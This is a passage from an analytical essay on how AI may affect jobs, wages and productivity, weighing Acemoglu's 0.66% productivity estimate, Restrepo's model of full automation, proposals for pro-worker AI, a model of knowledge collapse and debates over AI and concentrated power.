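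Economists also differ on who suffers most. The payroll study points to the young, while Goldman found that among people who have lost a job to AI, those aged 35 and over suffer most (Lichtenberg, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Both findings can be true, because young people can fail to get a first job while older people struggle to find another, but the two problems would call for different remedies.

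Autor and Thompson's theory of automation differs from Acemoglu and Restrepo's. Simply counting lost tasks implies that all automation affects the workers who do them in much the same way. In lecture slides from MIT Economics (2026), Autor considers an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. If machines take over the expert tasks, employment rises and wages stagnate or fall, but if they take over the inexpert ones, wages rise and employment stagnates or falls. His theory concerns the tasks that remain, so it is less useful if machines can do all of them.

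### Whether people keep an advantage

The economists' earlier guesses about what machines couldn't do have turned out to be poor. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane listed medical diagnosis, legal writing, and forming and testing hypotheses as tasks in which computers would help people, not replace them, and truck driving as a task that computers would hardly affect. Language models now draft legal documents and suggest diagnoses, and Waymo runs driverless cars in San Francisco. The list assumed that a program needs explicit rules, but programs can now learn from examples.

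People still do most of this work, and the failure of one list doesn't prove that every list will fail. Acemoglu said in August that AI needs "a lot of detailed babysitting". Supervising it is a new task that employs many people, although companies already use AI to check AI. If Brooks is right about robot hands, plumbers and nurses will keep an advantage for longer than lawyers. Customers may also keep paying people to do jobs that a machine could do, as they do when they watch chess players who would lose to a chess program on a phone.

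Economists' more general answer is comparative advantage. People can find work even if machines are better at everything, provided there aren't enough machines to do it all. Suppose a computer chip can produce either 100 legal briefs or ten lesson plans in an hour, and a person can produce one of either. The chip is better at both, but each lesson plan it writes means ten fewer briefs, while a person who writes one gives up only one brief, so it makes sense to leave the lesson plans to people.

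Comparative advantage can guarantee people work, but not enough pay to live on. If an hour on an AI chip costs $3 and the chip can write a lesson plan for 30 cents, no school has a reason to pay a person more than 30 cents for one. People earn a good wage only while the computing power that could replace them is expensive or has much more valuable uses.

### If AI does the new tasks too

Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that people have a comparative advantage in new tasks. That was historically reasonable, because a person can learn an unfamiliar job in weeks, while engineers used to need years to build a machine for it. In their 2018 paper, when automation pushes wages down, people become cheaper to hire, so inventors have less reason to automate and more reason to create tasks for people. But the paper also allows for a long-run outcome in which capital is so cheap that companies automate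 everything.

AGI would by definition remove people's advantage in new cognitive tasks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Anyone who expects AGI soon therefore can't take much comfort from the 60% of workers whose job titles were introduced after 1940. Autor and colleagues counted only new work done by people. They write that inventions may well have created new tasks for machines too, but that they couldn't measure these.

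New work could lose much of its value well before AI can do all of it. If an economy invents 100 new tasks for people every year and machines take over each one after 20 years, people have 2,000 such tasks at any time. If machines take over after only two years, the same rate of invention leaves people with 200 tasks, and few workers would spend two years training for one that lasts only that long.

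In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines what happens if AI can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work. In this scenario, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some supplementary work because there is little reason to replace them. One of his examples of bottleneck work, quoted in Fortune (2026), is reducing existential risks, so machines might end up doing that too.

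Wages in Restrepo's model settle at the value of the computing power it would take to reproduce a person's work. In a simplified version, output is proportional to C + H, where C is the computing power the economy has and H is the computing power needed to reproduce all human work. Workers' share of income is H/(C + H). If C equals H, workers receive half. If C grows to 99 times H, output is 50 times larger and workers receive 1% of it. Their total pay is the same in both cases, and all of the growth goes to the owners of the computers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, call the predictions striking and praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms.

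Autor treats this as a real possibility but doesn't predict it. The open questions in his lecture slides *LAIbor Economics* (2026) include whether new tasks will appear, how many, how quickly and for which skills. He wrote in 2015 that if machines made human labor superfluous, the main economic problem would be distribution, not scarcity. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), he and Thompson consider how an end to labor scarcity would affect the organization of society, income distribution and the stability of democracy.

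Acemoglu thinks this case is far off and that companies are wrong to aim for it. The MIT Stone Center quotes him calling the sale of AI agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition". He wants developers to design agents that improve human abilities instead. He is more alarmed than Autor about what would happen if companies succeeded, because he doubts that liberal democracy could survive mass joblessness.

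People could live very well in Restrepo's economy if everyone owned part of the computing power, because output would be enormous and they could work as little as they liked. If a few people owned all of it, everyone else would depend on their generosity and could no longer threaten to strike. Obsolescence would become an existential risk only if such an arrangement left most people permanently powerless.

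## How large an economic effect Acemoglu expects

Acemoglu expects the economy of 2034 to be very far from Restrepo's, in which AI does all the work that matters. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. A gain of that size would be worth roughly $200 billion a year in an economy the size of today's United States. But when he first circulated the paper in 2024, Goldman Sachs was forecasting that AI could add 7% to world output.

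### Where the 0.66% comes from

Acemoglu's estimate uses Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. When a task gets somewhat cheaper, the whole economy's productivity rises by roughly the task's share of GDP times the cost saving. If companies spend 2% of GDP on bookkeeping and software cuts the cost by 10%, they free up 0.2% of GDP to spend on something else. For AI, the formula is:

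TFP gain ≈ (GDP share of the tasks affected) × (average cost saving on those tasks)

Acemoglu took the inputs from other people's research:

1. Tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up account for about 20% of GDP. This comes from a study by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania.
2. Companies could profitably automate about 23% of that work within ten years. The affected tasks are therefore 20% × 23% = 4.6% of GDP.
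3. AI saves about 27% of the labor cost of a task. This is the average of 40% in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and 14% in a study of customer service agents.
4. Labor is only about 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so the saving in total cost is 27% × 53.5%, or about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

He thought even this was probably too high, because both experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In an easy task, people can tell whether the result is good, and the right action doesn't depend much on circumstances. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard, because the answer depends on many details and the doctor may never learn whether she was right. Acemoglu classed roughly a quarter of the affected work as hard and assumed that AI would save about a quarter as much on it as on easy work. That lowers the estimate to about 0.53%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel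 Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, instead gives 0.55%, and a GDP increase of 1% to 1.5%. GDP rises by more than TFP because companies also invest in new equipment.

### What drives the result

The theorem is not very controversial for small changes, so most of the argument is about the inputs. The table changes the inputs one at a time and then all together. The higher values are only illustrative and don't represent anyone's forecast.

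| Inputs | GDP share exposed | Profitable to automate | Saving in total cost | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| More exposure | 50% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| More automation | 20% | 60% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| Larger savings | 20% | 23% | 30% | 1.4% |
| All three changes | 50% | 60% | 30% | 9.0% |

No single change raises the estimate above 2%, but together the changes multiply it by almost 14. Someone who is slightly more optimistic than Acemoglu on every point will therefore expect a much larger total effect.

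MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who assumed that 60% of GDP was exposed to AI, that companies would profitably automate half of it, and that AI would save 40% of labor costs. With their inputs, the same formula gives a productivity gain of 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. That is 0.68 percentage points a year, the bottom of the range they gave in 2024, which went up to 1.3. In September 2026, Aghion, who has also won the Nobel prize in economics, told a conference that AI could add about 1.08 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, according to 第一财经's *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点* (2026).

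*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three scenarios for 2030 instead of a single forecast. The modest scenario raises TFP by 0.7% over six years, which is close to Acemoglu's total but sooner. The substantial scenario raises it by 3.1% and the extreme one by 13.4%. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows by 15% a year. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic benefits from high expectations of AI. But the authors don't say which scenario is most likely, and they thank Acemoglu, Autor and Restrepo for comments on a draft.

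Acemoglu's framework can also give results not far from his own. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combined the framework with a timeline based on how quickly earlier technologies spread, and estimated that AI would raise GDP by about 1.5% by 2035.

### Whether the inputs are out of date

All of Acemoglu's inputs describe early systems. Noy and Zhang tested the ChatGPT of early 2023, and the customer service agents used an even older model. The 23% comes from a study of whether companies would save enough in wages to pay for computer vision systems that inspect things by camera. A company often has to build such a system for one job, whereas it can use the same language model for hundreds, so the true share for language models could easily be higher.

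In *AI Economics*, Adhikari (2026) compared Acemoglu's estimate with one based on Anthropic's records of how people use its models. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 16, although both assume that AI can affect work that accounts for 18% to 20% of wages. Adhikari attributes the gap to how fast people work with AI, which is 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as without it in laboratory experiments but 9 to 12 times as fast in the usage data.

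In Acemoglu's formula, speed can't be the whole explanation. Someone who works ten times as fast saves 90% of the labor cost, which is only 3.3 times the 27% he assumed. Even if AI did the affected work for free, his other inputs would limit the gain to about 2.5%. Getting near a factor of 16 also requires assuming that companies will automate far more than 23% of the exposed work, so how widely they adopt AI matters at least as much as how fast it makes people.

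The usage data probably overstates the gain too, because people use AI for the tasks it is good at. An experiment that assigns the tasks avoids this problem, but its result goes out of date as newer models replace the one it tested. The right figure for today's models is most likely between the usage estimate and the experimental one, so 27% would still be too low.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appeared small so far. American productivity had picked up recently, but Carollo and colleagues thought the causes probably predated generative AI, which most companies were using lightly or not at all. Acemoglu predicted a small effect, but the Penn Wharton economists, who forecast a larger total, would also have expected little so early, so official statistics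 don't yet show whose forecast is more accurate.

### New products and faster science

The formula counts only savings on work that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, lists the four ways Acemoglu thought AI could affect productivity. AI could automate more tasks, make workers better at the tasks they keep, improve machines that already do a task, or create new tasks and products. His estimate comes almost entirely from the first two.

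New products are a serious omission. Someone who valued the early internet by the postage it would save would have missed most of its later uses. Acemoglu agrees that the big gains are in new products, and told Lichtenberg that podcasts had greatly expanded the demand for news. But he doesn't expect companies to develop enough of them by 2034, because he thinks they are aiming at automation instead. In the paper he also pointed out that some new products are bad. A company that pays for more manipulative advertising, or for protection against AI-assisted hackers, adds to GDP without making anybody better off than before.

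Acemoglu left out science for a different reason. He acknowledged that AI might transform research, but didn't think advances on that scale were likely within ten years, though in mathematics they took about two and a half years.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of these were full solutions and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also reports a proposed way to reconcile gravity with quantum theory, and several combinatorial conjectures that a 16-year-old settled with AI on her laptop.

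Acemoglu was wrong about how soon AI would make major scientific advances, at least in mathematics. His formula can't be used to tell whether he was also wrong about productivity. Mathematicians' salaries are such a tiny part of GDP that the formula would predict almost no gain even if theorems cost nothing to produce. Nearly all of a theorem's economic value comes later, when somebody uses it to make something.

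That may take a long time. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. One of them is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners do constantly, but the improvement is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to use it. He also thought that people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics leads to advances in science and technology. If mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, he had no doubt that some would prove useful.

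For the proofs to affect output by 2034, someone has to find a use for the ideas, build a product, and sell it to companies that, as Brooks says, adopt things slowly. Researchers in most other sciences also need experiments, which take time however clever the theory is. The proofs therefore don't refute the 0.66% figure, but they remove the main reason Acemoglu gave for ignoring science. A forecast to 2044 that leaves science out would be very hard to defend.

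Acemoglu also has a theory of how AI could slow the growth of knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which people who work out an answer for themselves also add a little to what everybody knows. If AI agents give each person good enough advice, people stop making the effort, and the common stock of knowledge shrinks. The model depends on new knowledge coming from people. An AI that proves theorems adds to the stock itself, though Aaronson's worry about whether humans will understand the results is closely related to Acemoglu's.

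### What Acemoglu said in 2026

In July 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Acemoglu whether he wanted to revise his estimate. Acemoglu said he would raise it "a little bit, but not radically" (Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, 2026). He said the models had advanced faster than he had expected in 2024, but the applications that ordinary companies need had developed "pretty sluggishly".

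He was less sure about agents. He said it would be a game-changer if, within two or three years, they helped produce many applications that small and medium-sized businesses could buy off the shelf. He still expected progress to be somewhat slow.

Cowen suggested that AI might add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as he thought computers had in the late 1990s. Over ten years that is about 5%, nearly eight times Acemoglu's original figure. Acemoglu said this would be amazing and he wished it were true. He pointed out that the 1990s boom followed some 20 years of investment, and that productivity growth over the whole period was not especially fast. He expects the same from AI, with one or two very good years in an otherwise ordinary decade.

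Before the October proofs, Acemoglu was asked about his own research. He said economists were using AI mainly to save labor, and he knew nobody who was getting ideas from it that they couldn't have had otherwise. He praised earlier proofs in August, and in October he called AI "potentially very important and transformative", but he did not give a new estimate.

Gans (2026), in *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths*, drew a much bolder conclusion from the October release. He thinks mathematicians are only the first to face this disruption, and that nearly every knowledge worker will probably face it over the next year or so. Mathematics is a favorable case for AI, however, because Lean can check a proof. In Acemoglu's terms, proving theorems is an easy task to learn, though extremely hard for people, while managing a sales team is a hard one. If agents become reliable by the end of 2027 at work that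 nobody can check automatically, Acemoglu's adjustment for hard tasks will look like a mistake.

### AGI and the small estimate

Acemoglu thinks that very large gains from automation would need something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. He told Lichtenberg in June that current models can't read a room or connect ideas from different fields in ways that aren't obvious, and that they fail where human judgment is most valuable. His claim about connecting ideas looks weaker now, given how the Riemann hypothesis was solved, but the other two are harder to test with mathematics.

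Acemoglu's doubt about AGI supports his small estimate of 0.66%, but citing the estimate as evidence that AGI is far off is circular. He assumed at the start that companies would automate 4.6% of the economy's work, so his calculation can't show that they won't automate 90% of it.

The figure is best read as a forecast for a decade without AGI. Another forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving within the decade, and expect AI to raise productivity by 30% if AGI arrives and by 1% if it doesn't. Her average forecast would be 6.8%, nearly all of it from the scenario in which AGI arrives. She could agree with Acemoglu about a decade without AGI and still publish a very different number.

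### Whether a small effect makes catastrophe less likely

A small economic effect would be good evidence against one of Tegmark's fears, that AI will make people economically obsolete. If companies automate less than 5% of the economy's work by 2034, that will not have happened by then.

Acemoglu's estimate is much weaker evidence about loss of control than about economic growth. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which weights each task by its share of GDP, and the tasks that matter most for a catastrophe, such as breaking into computers and designing viruses, have tiny shares. Nuclear weapons have also added very little to productivity since 1945, but they could still cause a catastrophe.

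Some harm from AI has come before the productivity gains. Krugman's *Hack Apocalypse Now* (2026) describes how government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline in October after researchers used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites depend on. Some hackers were already exploiting the flaws. The disruption was temporary and nowhere near existential, but it didn't require companies to reorganize their work around AI first.

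The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for a stronger link. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but through people and institutions. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, which is how Tegmark described superintelligence in October. If AI can gain power only as people deploy it, slow deployment limits the danger as well as the profits, and gives everyone time to fix what goes wrong.

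Tegmark would reject that condition. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* identifies three questions that divide economic forecasters: whether AI's uneven abilities are temporary, how much institutions slow it down, and whether it can automate innovation. Slow institutions can hold back productivity for decades without stopping a laboratory from using AI to build better AI. If the laboratory succeeds, productivity statistics might still look ordinary when a dangerous system appears, and Acemoglu's forecast could be accurate until then.

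## The direction of technology and the concentration of power

Acemoglu's small estimate doesn't reassure him about AI. If companies replace people with software that saves little money, workers lose their pay and society gains hardly anything. He thinks companies are choosing this use of AI over better ones, and can do so because too few people have a say in the decision. He and Johnson made the general argument in *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of technology over the past thousand years.

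### The argument of *Power and Progress*

The book's argument has four premises:

1. Technology has no fixed path. The same knowledge can go into machines that replace workers or tools that make workers more capable.
2. People with power choose the path. They have money and political influence, and they are often good at persuading everyone else that their own vision is progress.
3. The people who choose today favor automation and surveillance.
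4. Most people share in the gains only if they can push back, for example through unions and elections.

Acemoglu and Johnson reject what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that wages rise whenever productivity does. "There's nothing automatic about shared prosperity", Acemoglu says in Prospect's *Daron Acemoglu*. He and Johnson argue that employers must also want more workers, which depends on new tasks, and that workers need some bargaining power.

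### What happened to the weavers

In the late 18th century, British inventors automated the spinning of cotton. Fewer workers could make far more yarn, so yarn became cheap and the industry needed more weavers to turn it into cloth. Then factory owners automated weaving too. Handloom weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the 19th century, according to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). The mills mostly hired children and unmarried women, who needed little training and often worked in filthy and dangerous conditions.

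The economist David Ricardo had assumed that new machinery would create enough jobs for the people it displaced, but in 1821 he wrote that replacing labor with machines was often very harmful to workers. According to Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), Acemoglu and Johnson think he changed his mind because he had entered Parliament and learned what was happening in the cotton industry. The weavers could do little about it because Parliament had banned unions in 1799 and refused them a minimum wage in 1808.

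British wages did eventually rise. Acemoglu and colleagues give most of the credit to new work on the railways, in engineering and in offices.

Several parts of this history are open to dispute. Jacobin cites a much smaller figure, a fall of at least 25% in weavers' real wages, from a 2024 paper by Acemoglu and Johnson. Prices dropped after the Napoleonic Wars, so the larger figure may not be adjusted for prices.

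The fall in handloom weavers' earnings is better established than its cause. Earnings were already dropping before 1813, when Britain had only about 2,400 power looms and perhaps 200,000 handloom weavers. The historian Duncan Bythell blamed much of the fall on how easy plain cotton weaving was to learn, which drew too many people into the trade. Historians also disagree about how workers in general fared. Robert Allen's estimates show real wages growing much more slowly than output until about 1840, while Gregory Clark's show them rising sooner and faster.

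The weavers' history is good evidence that a technology can enrich a country and still ruin a large group of workers for the rest of their lives. It is weaker evidence that wages rise only when workers have the power to demand more. Wages were growing by the middle of the century, but most working-class men couldn't vote until 1867 or 1884. Parliament had legalized unions and limited child labor earlier, which may have helped, but employers' growing need for workers could have raised wages more.

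### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" if it replaces workers but does the job hardly any better or more cheaply. Self-checkout machines are a common example, since the customer does much of the cashier's work.

Suppose a company pays 1,000 clerks a total of $50 million a year (the figures are invented). Software that does their work for $48 million a year saves $2 million, while software that does it for $10 million saves $40 million. All 1,000 clerks lose their jobs either way, but the cheaper software frees $38 million more a year for lower prices, investment and dividends, and spending that money creates jobs elsewhere.

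A company can profit from automation that makes the economy poorer. Suppose the clerks earn $50 million in total because their employer shares its high profits with them, but could earn only $40 million in other jobs. If the company replaces them with the $48 million software, it gains $2 million and they lose $10 million, a net loss of $8 million. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies aim automation at workers who earn more than they could elsewhere.

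### Why they think AI is misdirected

The US tax code adds to the problem by taxing companies much more heavily for hiring people than for buying equipment or software. If taxes on wages raised the cost of employing the clerks to $54 million, their employer would save money by buying software for $52 million, even though the software costs more than the clerks' pay.

The leading AI companies know how to build automation software and sell it to large businesses, so they keep making more of it. Because they also dominate the market, start-ups that hope to sell products to them or be bought by them have good reason to build whatever fits the big companies' business.

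The pursuit of AGI is another cause. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", which makes replacing workers the goal. A company that expects AGI within a few years also has little reason to train its staff or buy tools that take years to pay off. This expectation can therefore steer investment away from workers even if AGI never arrives. Acemoglu and colleagues think it is foolish to treat AGI's arrival as certain. Acemoglu complained on Conversations with Tyler that trying to reach AGI through language models is "sucking all of our energy and all of our resources".

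Surveillance is their clearest example of a harmful use. Teleperformance, a call center company, has used AI in Colombia to watch employees through cameras in their homes. The system flags workers who eat at their desks or look at their phones and sends screenshots to their managers. An employer who can make people work hard by watching them has less reason to motivate them with good pay.

These examples show that misuse happens, but they don't show how common it is. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI investment goes into automation, and that they rely on anecdotes. They also consider whether tools for workers are less profitable or harder to build. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, but they can't rule it out.

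They have better evidence about earlier technology. Workers' share of the value added in American manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016, and their share of national income fell from 58% to 52%. Acemoglu told Cowen that studies of individual companies and industries clearly show automation lowering labor's share, but granted that the picture is more complicated for whole economies. Cowen said the national share fell only from 62% to 60% after counting the stock that companies give their employees, and called the decline "hardly a tragedy". Even if Acemoglu is right about robots and office software, AI might turn out differently, as he says himself in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (Acemoglu, 2026).

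### What pro-worker AI means

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five kinds and consider only one of them unambiguously pro-worker.

| Kind of technology | Example | Is it pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at their present tasks | An electric cable stripper | Unclear, because prices may fall as output rises |
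| Improves a machine that workers already use | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Automates a task | A robot that installs cables | No |
| Creates new tasks for people | Fiber-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to install | Yes |
| Lets less expert workers do an expert's task | A fingertip sensor that measures blood oxygen without a laboratory test | Unclear, because newcomers gain and the experts may lose |

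One of their examples comes from a Chinese delivery platform. Its drivers have to phone customers to get into locked buildings, so deaf and hard-of-hearing drivers received worse reviews. In 2024 the platform added a chatbot that converts between text and speech. These drivers then did better than their hearing colleagues, probably because they had more experience. The chatbot was cheap and simple, and it made their existing skills more valuable.

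The three economists propose nine ways for the government to encourage such tools:

- Use public spending on health care and education to buy AI that supports nurses, teachers and similar workers.
- Hire AI experts into government, including a group that advises other agencies.
- Fund research on how AI and people can work well together.
- Award some public money through competitions for the best results.
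- Tax the hiring and training of workers no more heavily than equipment and software.
- Enforce antitrust law more strictly, so that start-ups depend less on the dominant companies.
- Give workers a say in how employers use AI, and limit intrusive monitoring.
- Give people legal rights over the expertise and creative work that companies use to train AI.
- Relax licensing rules, so that a nurse with good AI tools can do some of a doctor's tasks.

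The proposal about health care is the most practical, because American government programs pay for 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending. In 2009 Congress created payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic records. About 10% of hospitals had them then, and nearly all did within a decade. Public money can change which technology people use, but it doesn't guarantee that the technology helps them. Many doctors complain about the hours they spend typing into electronic records.

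None of the nine proposals would make companies give up on AGI, and the economists write that they have little to say about changing the ideology of a scientific field. The proposals also would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, so someone who shares Tegmark's fears would want other measures too.

### Whether anyone can recognize it in advance

In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans writes that the paper annoyed him because he still didn't know what pro-worker AI was after reading it. He wants technology to make people better off and more equal, but doubts that the label identifies which technology will do that.

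The paper's own examples give him some support. One is an AI assistant that helps aircraft mechanics diagnose faults. It lets experienced mechanics solve rarer problems, but it also lets beginners do work that once required experience. Whether experienced mechanics' pay rises or falls depends on how many beginners enter the trade and how much extra maintenance airlines want, and nobody knows either of these when an engineer is designing the assistant.

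People can't always tell from the software whether an employer will use it to support workers or control them. Acemoglu and colleagues praise an app that guides custodians through their cleaning tasks and checks the results by camera, and criticize the app Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers. They guess that the two apps use much the same technology. The difference is that the custodians' employer wants to support its workers, while Amazon wants to control its drivers. They admit that employers might find the custodians' app more profitable if they used it the way Amazon uses its app.

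Cowen asked Acemoglu whether a regulator would have to inspect every company's AI and decide whether it helped workers. Acemoglu said he had never argued for that and didn't want it. He would rather change what technology companies aspire to, with public policy in a supporting role.

This is a good answer for some of the remedies. Equal taxes on labor and software would discourage so-so automation without anyone having to classify products. But an official who buys AI for schools or awards research grants has to judge which tools will help teachers. She could run trials first and measure teachers' pay and workload as well as test scores, though some effects on pay take years to appear.

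### How good advice could destroy shared knowledge

Acemoglu also sees a danger in AI that gives people excellent advice. He, Kong and Ozdaglar built their model of knowledge collapse around decisions that require both general knowledge and knowledge of a person's own situation. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor who needs to know how stocks differ from bonds and how the economy is doing, and also how much risk she can bear and when she will need the money. Each kind of knowledge is more useful to her if she has the other.

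A person who studies a question for herself learns about her own situation and also gains general knowledge, a little of which reaches everyone else. She doesn't count that benefit to others when she decides how hard to study, so people study too little even without AI. If an AI agent advises her well on her own situation, she studies less and adds less to the shared stock of general knowledge. The smaller stock makes studying less rewarding for everyone who comes after her.

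A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can reinforce itself. If 1,000 people each add one unit of knowledge a year and a tenth of the stock goes out of date each year, the stock settles at 10,000 units, where additions equal losses. If AI leads people to halve their effort, the stock starts falling toward 5,000. As it falls, people have less to build on, so they cut their effort again, and the stock falls toward an even lower level. The decline stops only if their effort stops falling.

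Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge can eventually vanish if people's effort responds strongly enough to incentives and the AI's advice is more accurate than a certain threshold. People would then still get excellent personal advice, but they would make worse decisions overall because they had lost the general knowledge that goes with it. In the model, people are generally best off with AI of intermediate accuracy, and better ways of pooling what they learn always help.

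The model implies that if knowledge has already fallen too far, the government should impose a temporary moratorium on AI agents so that knowledge can recover, and then permanently cap their accuracy, as the Stone Center explains. This gives Acemoglu a theoretical case for restricting AI that has nothing to do with machines escaping control. The cap would be very hard to defend in practice, because a patient could fairly object to a law that made her medical advice worse for the sake of what other people might learn.

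In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is alike and that generations don't overlap. Real populations include older people who pass on what they know, and people who study because they enjoy it. She thinks including the older people would change the results about stability. This is a strong objection to the claim that knowledge would vanish completely, since a few enthusiasts could keep some of it alive. It is weaker against the claim that knowledge could shrink a lot, because they can't replace millions of people who each used to learn a little.

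The paper is also purely theoretical. It shows that a collapse is possible under its assumptions, but does not estimate how close any real society is to the threshold.

### The Economist's attack on Acemoglu

On August 17, 2026, The Economist published "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". Part of the article concerned the 2001 paper on colonial institutions that helped Acemoglu win the Nobel prize. Critics have long disputed that paper's data on how many European settlers died in different colonies. They may be right, but errors in that data wouldn't show that his views on AI are wrong.

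In a passage reproduced in the blog post *I can't help it, the road just rolls out behind me*, the magazine also complained that *Power and Progress* treats a thousand years of innovation largely as a story of elites capturing the benefits, and plays down how technology has made the average person many times richer than before the Industrial Revolution. Ozturk replies in *The Economist versus Acemoglu* that the gain is real but that the book is about who receives such gains, and when; the weavers died long before the average Briton became many times richer.

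His reply is fair, but The Economist still has a point. No amount of bargaining could have made people ten times richer without better technology, because there wasn't enough wealth to share. Acemoglu and Johnson need to show that ordinary people would have stayed poor without pushing back, and no one can rerun history to check.

The Economist also asked who "we" are when Acemoglu says we should steer AI. Companies can capture governments, regulators may not understand the technology, and unions don't represent everyone. Ozturk answers that executives and investors already steer AI, so leaving it to the market is also a political choice. That is true, but it doesn't show that governments would choose better, and their record of picking technologies is mixed.

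Much of the argument that followed was about motives. Acemoglu called the article "a hit piece". A Project Syndicate commentary reprinted by Dhaka Courier pointed out that the head of the magazine's largest shareholder sits on the board of Meta. Ozturk lists more connections like this but acknowledges that nobody has produced evidence that any company influenced the article. The connections are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't determine whether its claims are true.

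The economics blogger Noah Smith, quoted in The Economist, raised a better objection that week. Acemoglu and Autor had just published a paper with two colleagues arguing that a shortage of young workers leads companies to automate, which raises wages. Smith thinks this contradicts Acemoglu's warnings that automation lowers wages while adding little to productivity.

Acemoglu had already discussed that paper with Cowen in July, when he said automation isn't bad in itself and can be very useful when workers are scarce. Both claims can be true. A welding robot takes nobody's job in a town without enough welders, but elsewhere it may put 50 people out of work. This makes his advice harder to follow, because a government would have to know whether workers were scarce. AI may arrive in aging societies that are short of nurses but have plenty of office workers.

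Acemoglu's productivity estimate may well be too low, as The Economist argued. But more powerful AI would strengthen his argument about power, as Ozturk points out. Who owns AI matters far more if it ends up running much of the economy than if it adds only 0.66% to productivity in ten years.

### Whether open models disperse power

Cowen doubts that AI will concentrate power. He told Acemoglu that many large American companies already use open models, often Chinese ones, which anyone can download and run. Some people estimate that these models are only nine months behind the best private ones. Cowen expects competition to pass most of the gains on to users, as it did with electricity and antibiotics.

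Acemoglu said he goes back and forth on whether the makers of the leading models will end up with the power. He gave roughly a 30% probability that they won't, though he stressed that he was making the number up. Cowen asked why it wasn't 95%. Acemoglu replied that the enormous valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the rivalry between the United States and China, make sense only if the winner can expect to get most of the gains.

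That is evidence of what investors and governments believe, and they could be wrong. Investors have overpaid for many technologies that later became cheap and common. Acemoglu's other argument doesn't depend on what they believe. Even if anyone can copy a language model, its makers gather as much of the world's data as they can into one system, and everyone then relies on the same few systems. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues studied this in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, using a model where AI learns from people's beliefs and people then learn from the AI. In the model, learning reliably improved when people used specialized systems that drew on local data. Replacing those systems with a single global one made people worse informed about at least one thing.

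Cowen's point is strongest against the fear that one company will charge everyone whatever it likes. A few companies could still decide what AI is for, because a business that downloads a free model gets what the model's developers chose to build. Running the most capable models also takes expensive chips, and Acemoglu himself thinks the profits could go to chipmakers such as Nvidia, which would move power to a different company without spreading it much.

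Open models also make Tegmark's problem harder, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it. People who mostly fear a loss of control therefore have reason to oppose the most capable open models, even though those who mostly fear a monopoly should welcome open models.

### Whether entrenched power is an existential risk

If a small group used AI to oppress everyone else permanently, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Permanence is the difficult part, because tyrannies have always ended so far. Dictators die, soldiers refuse to shoot, workers strike, and rival countries invade.

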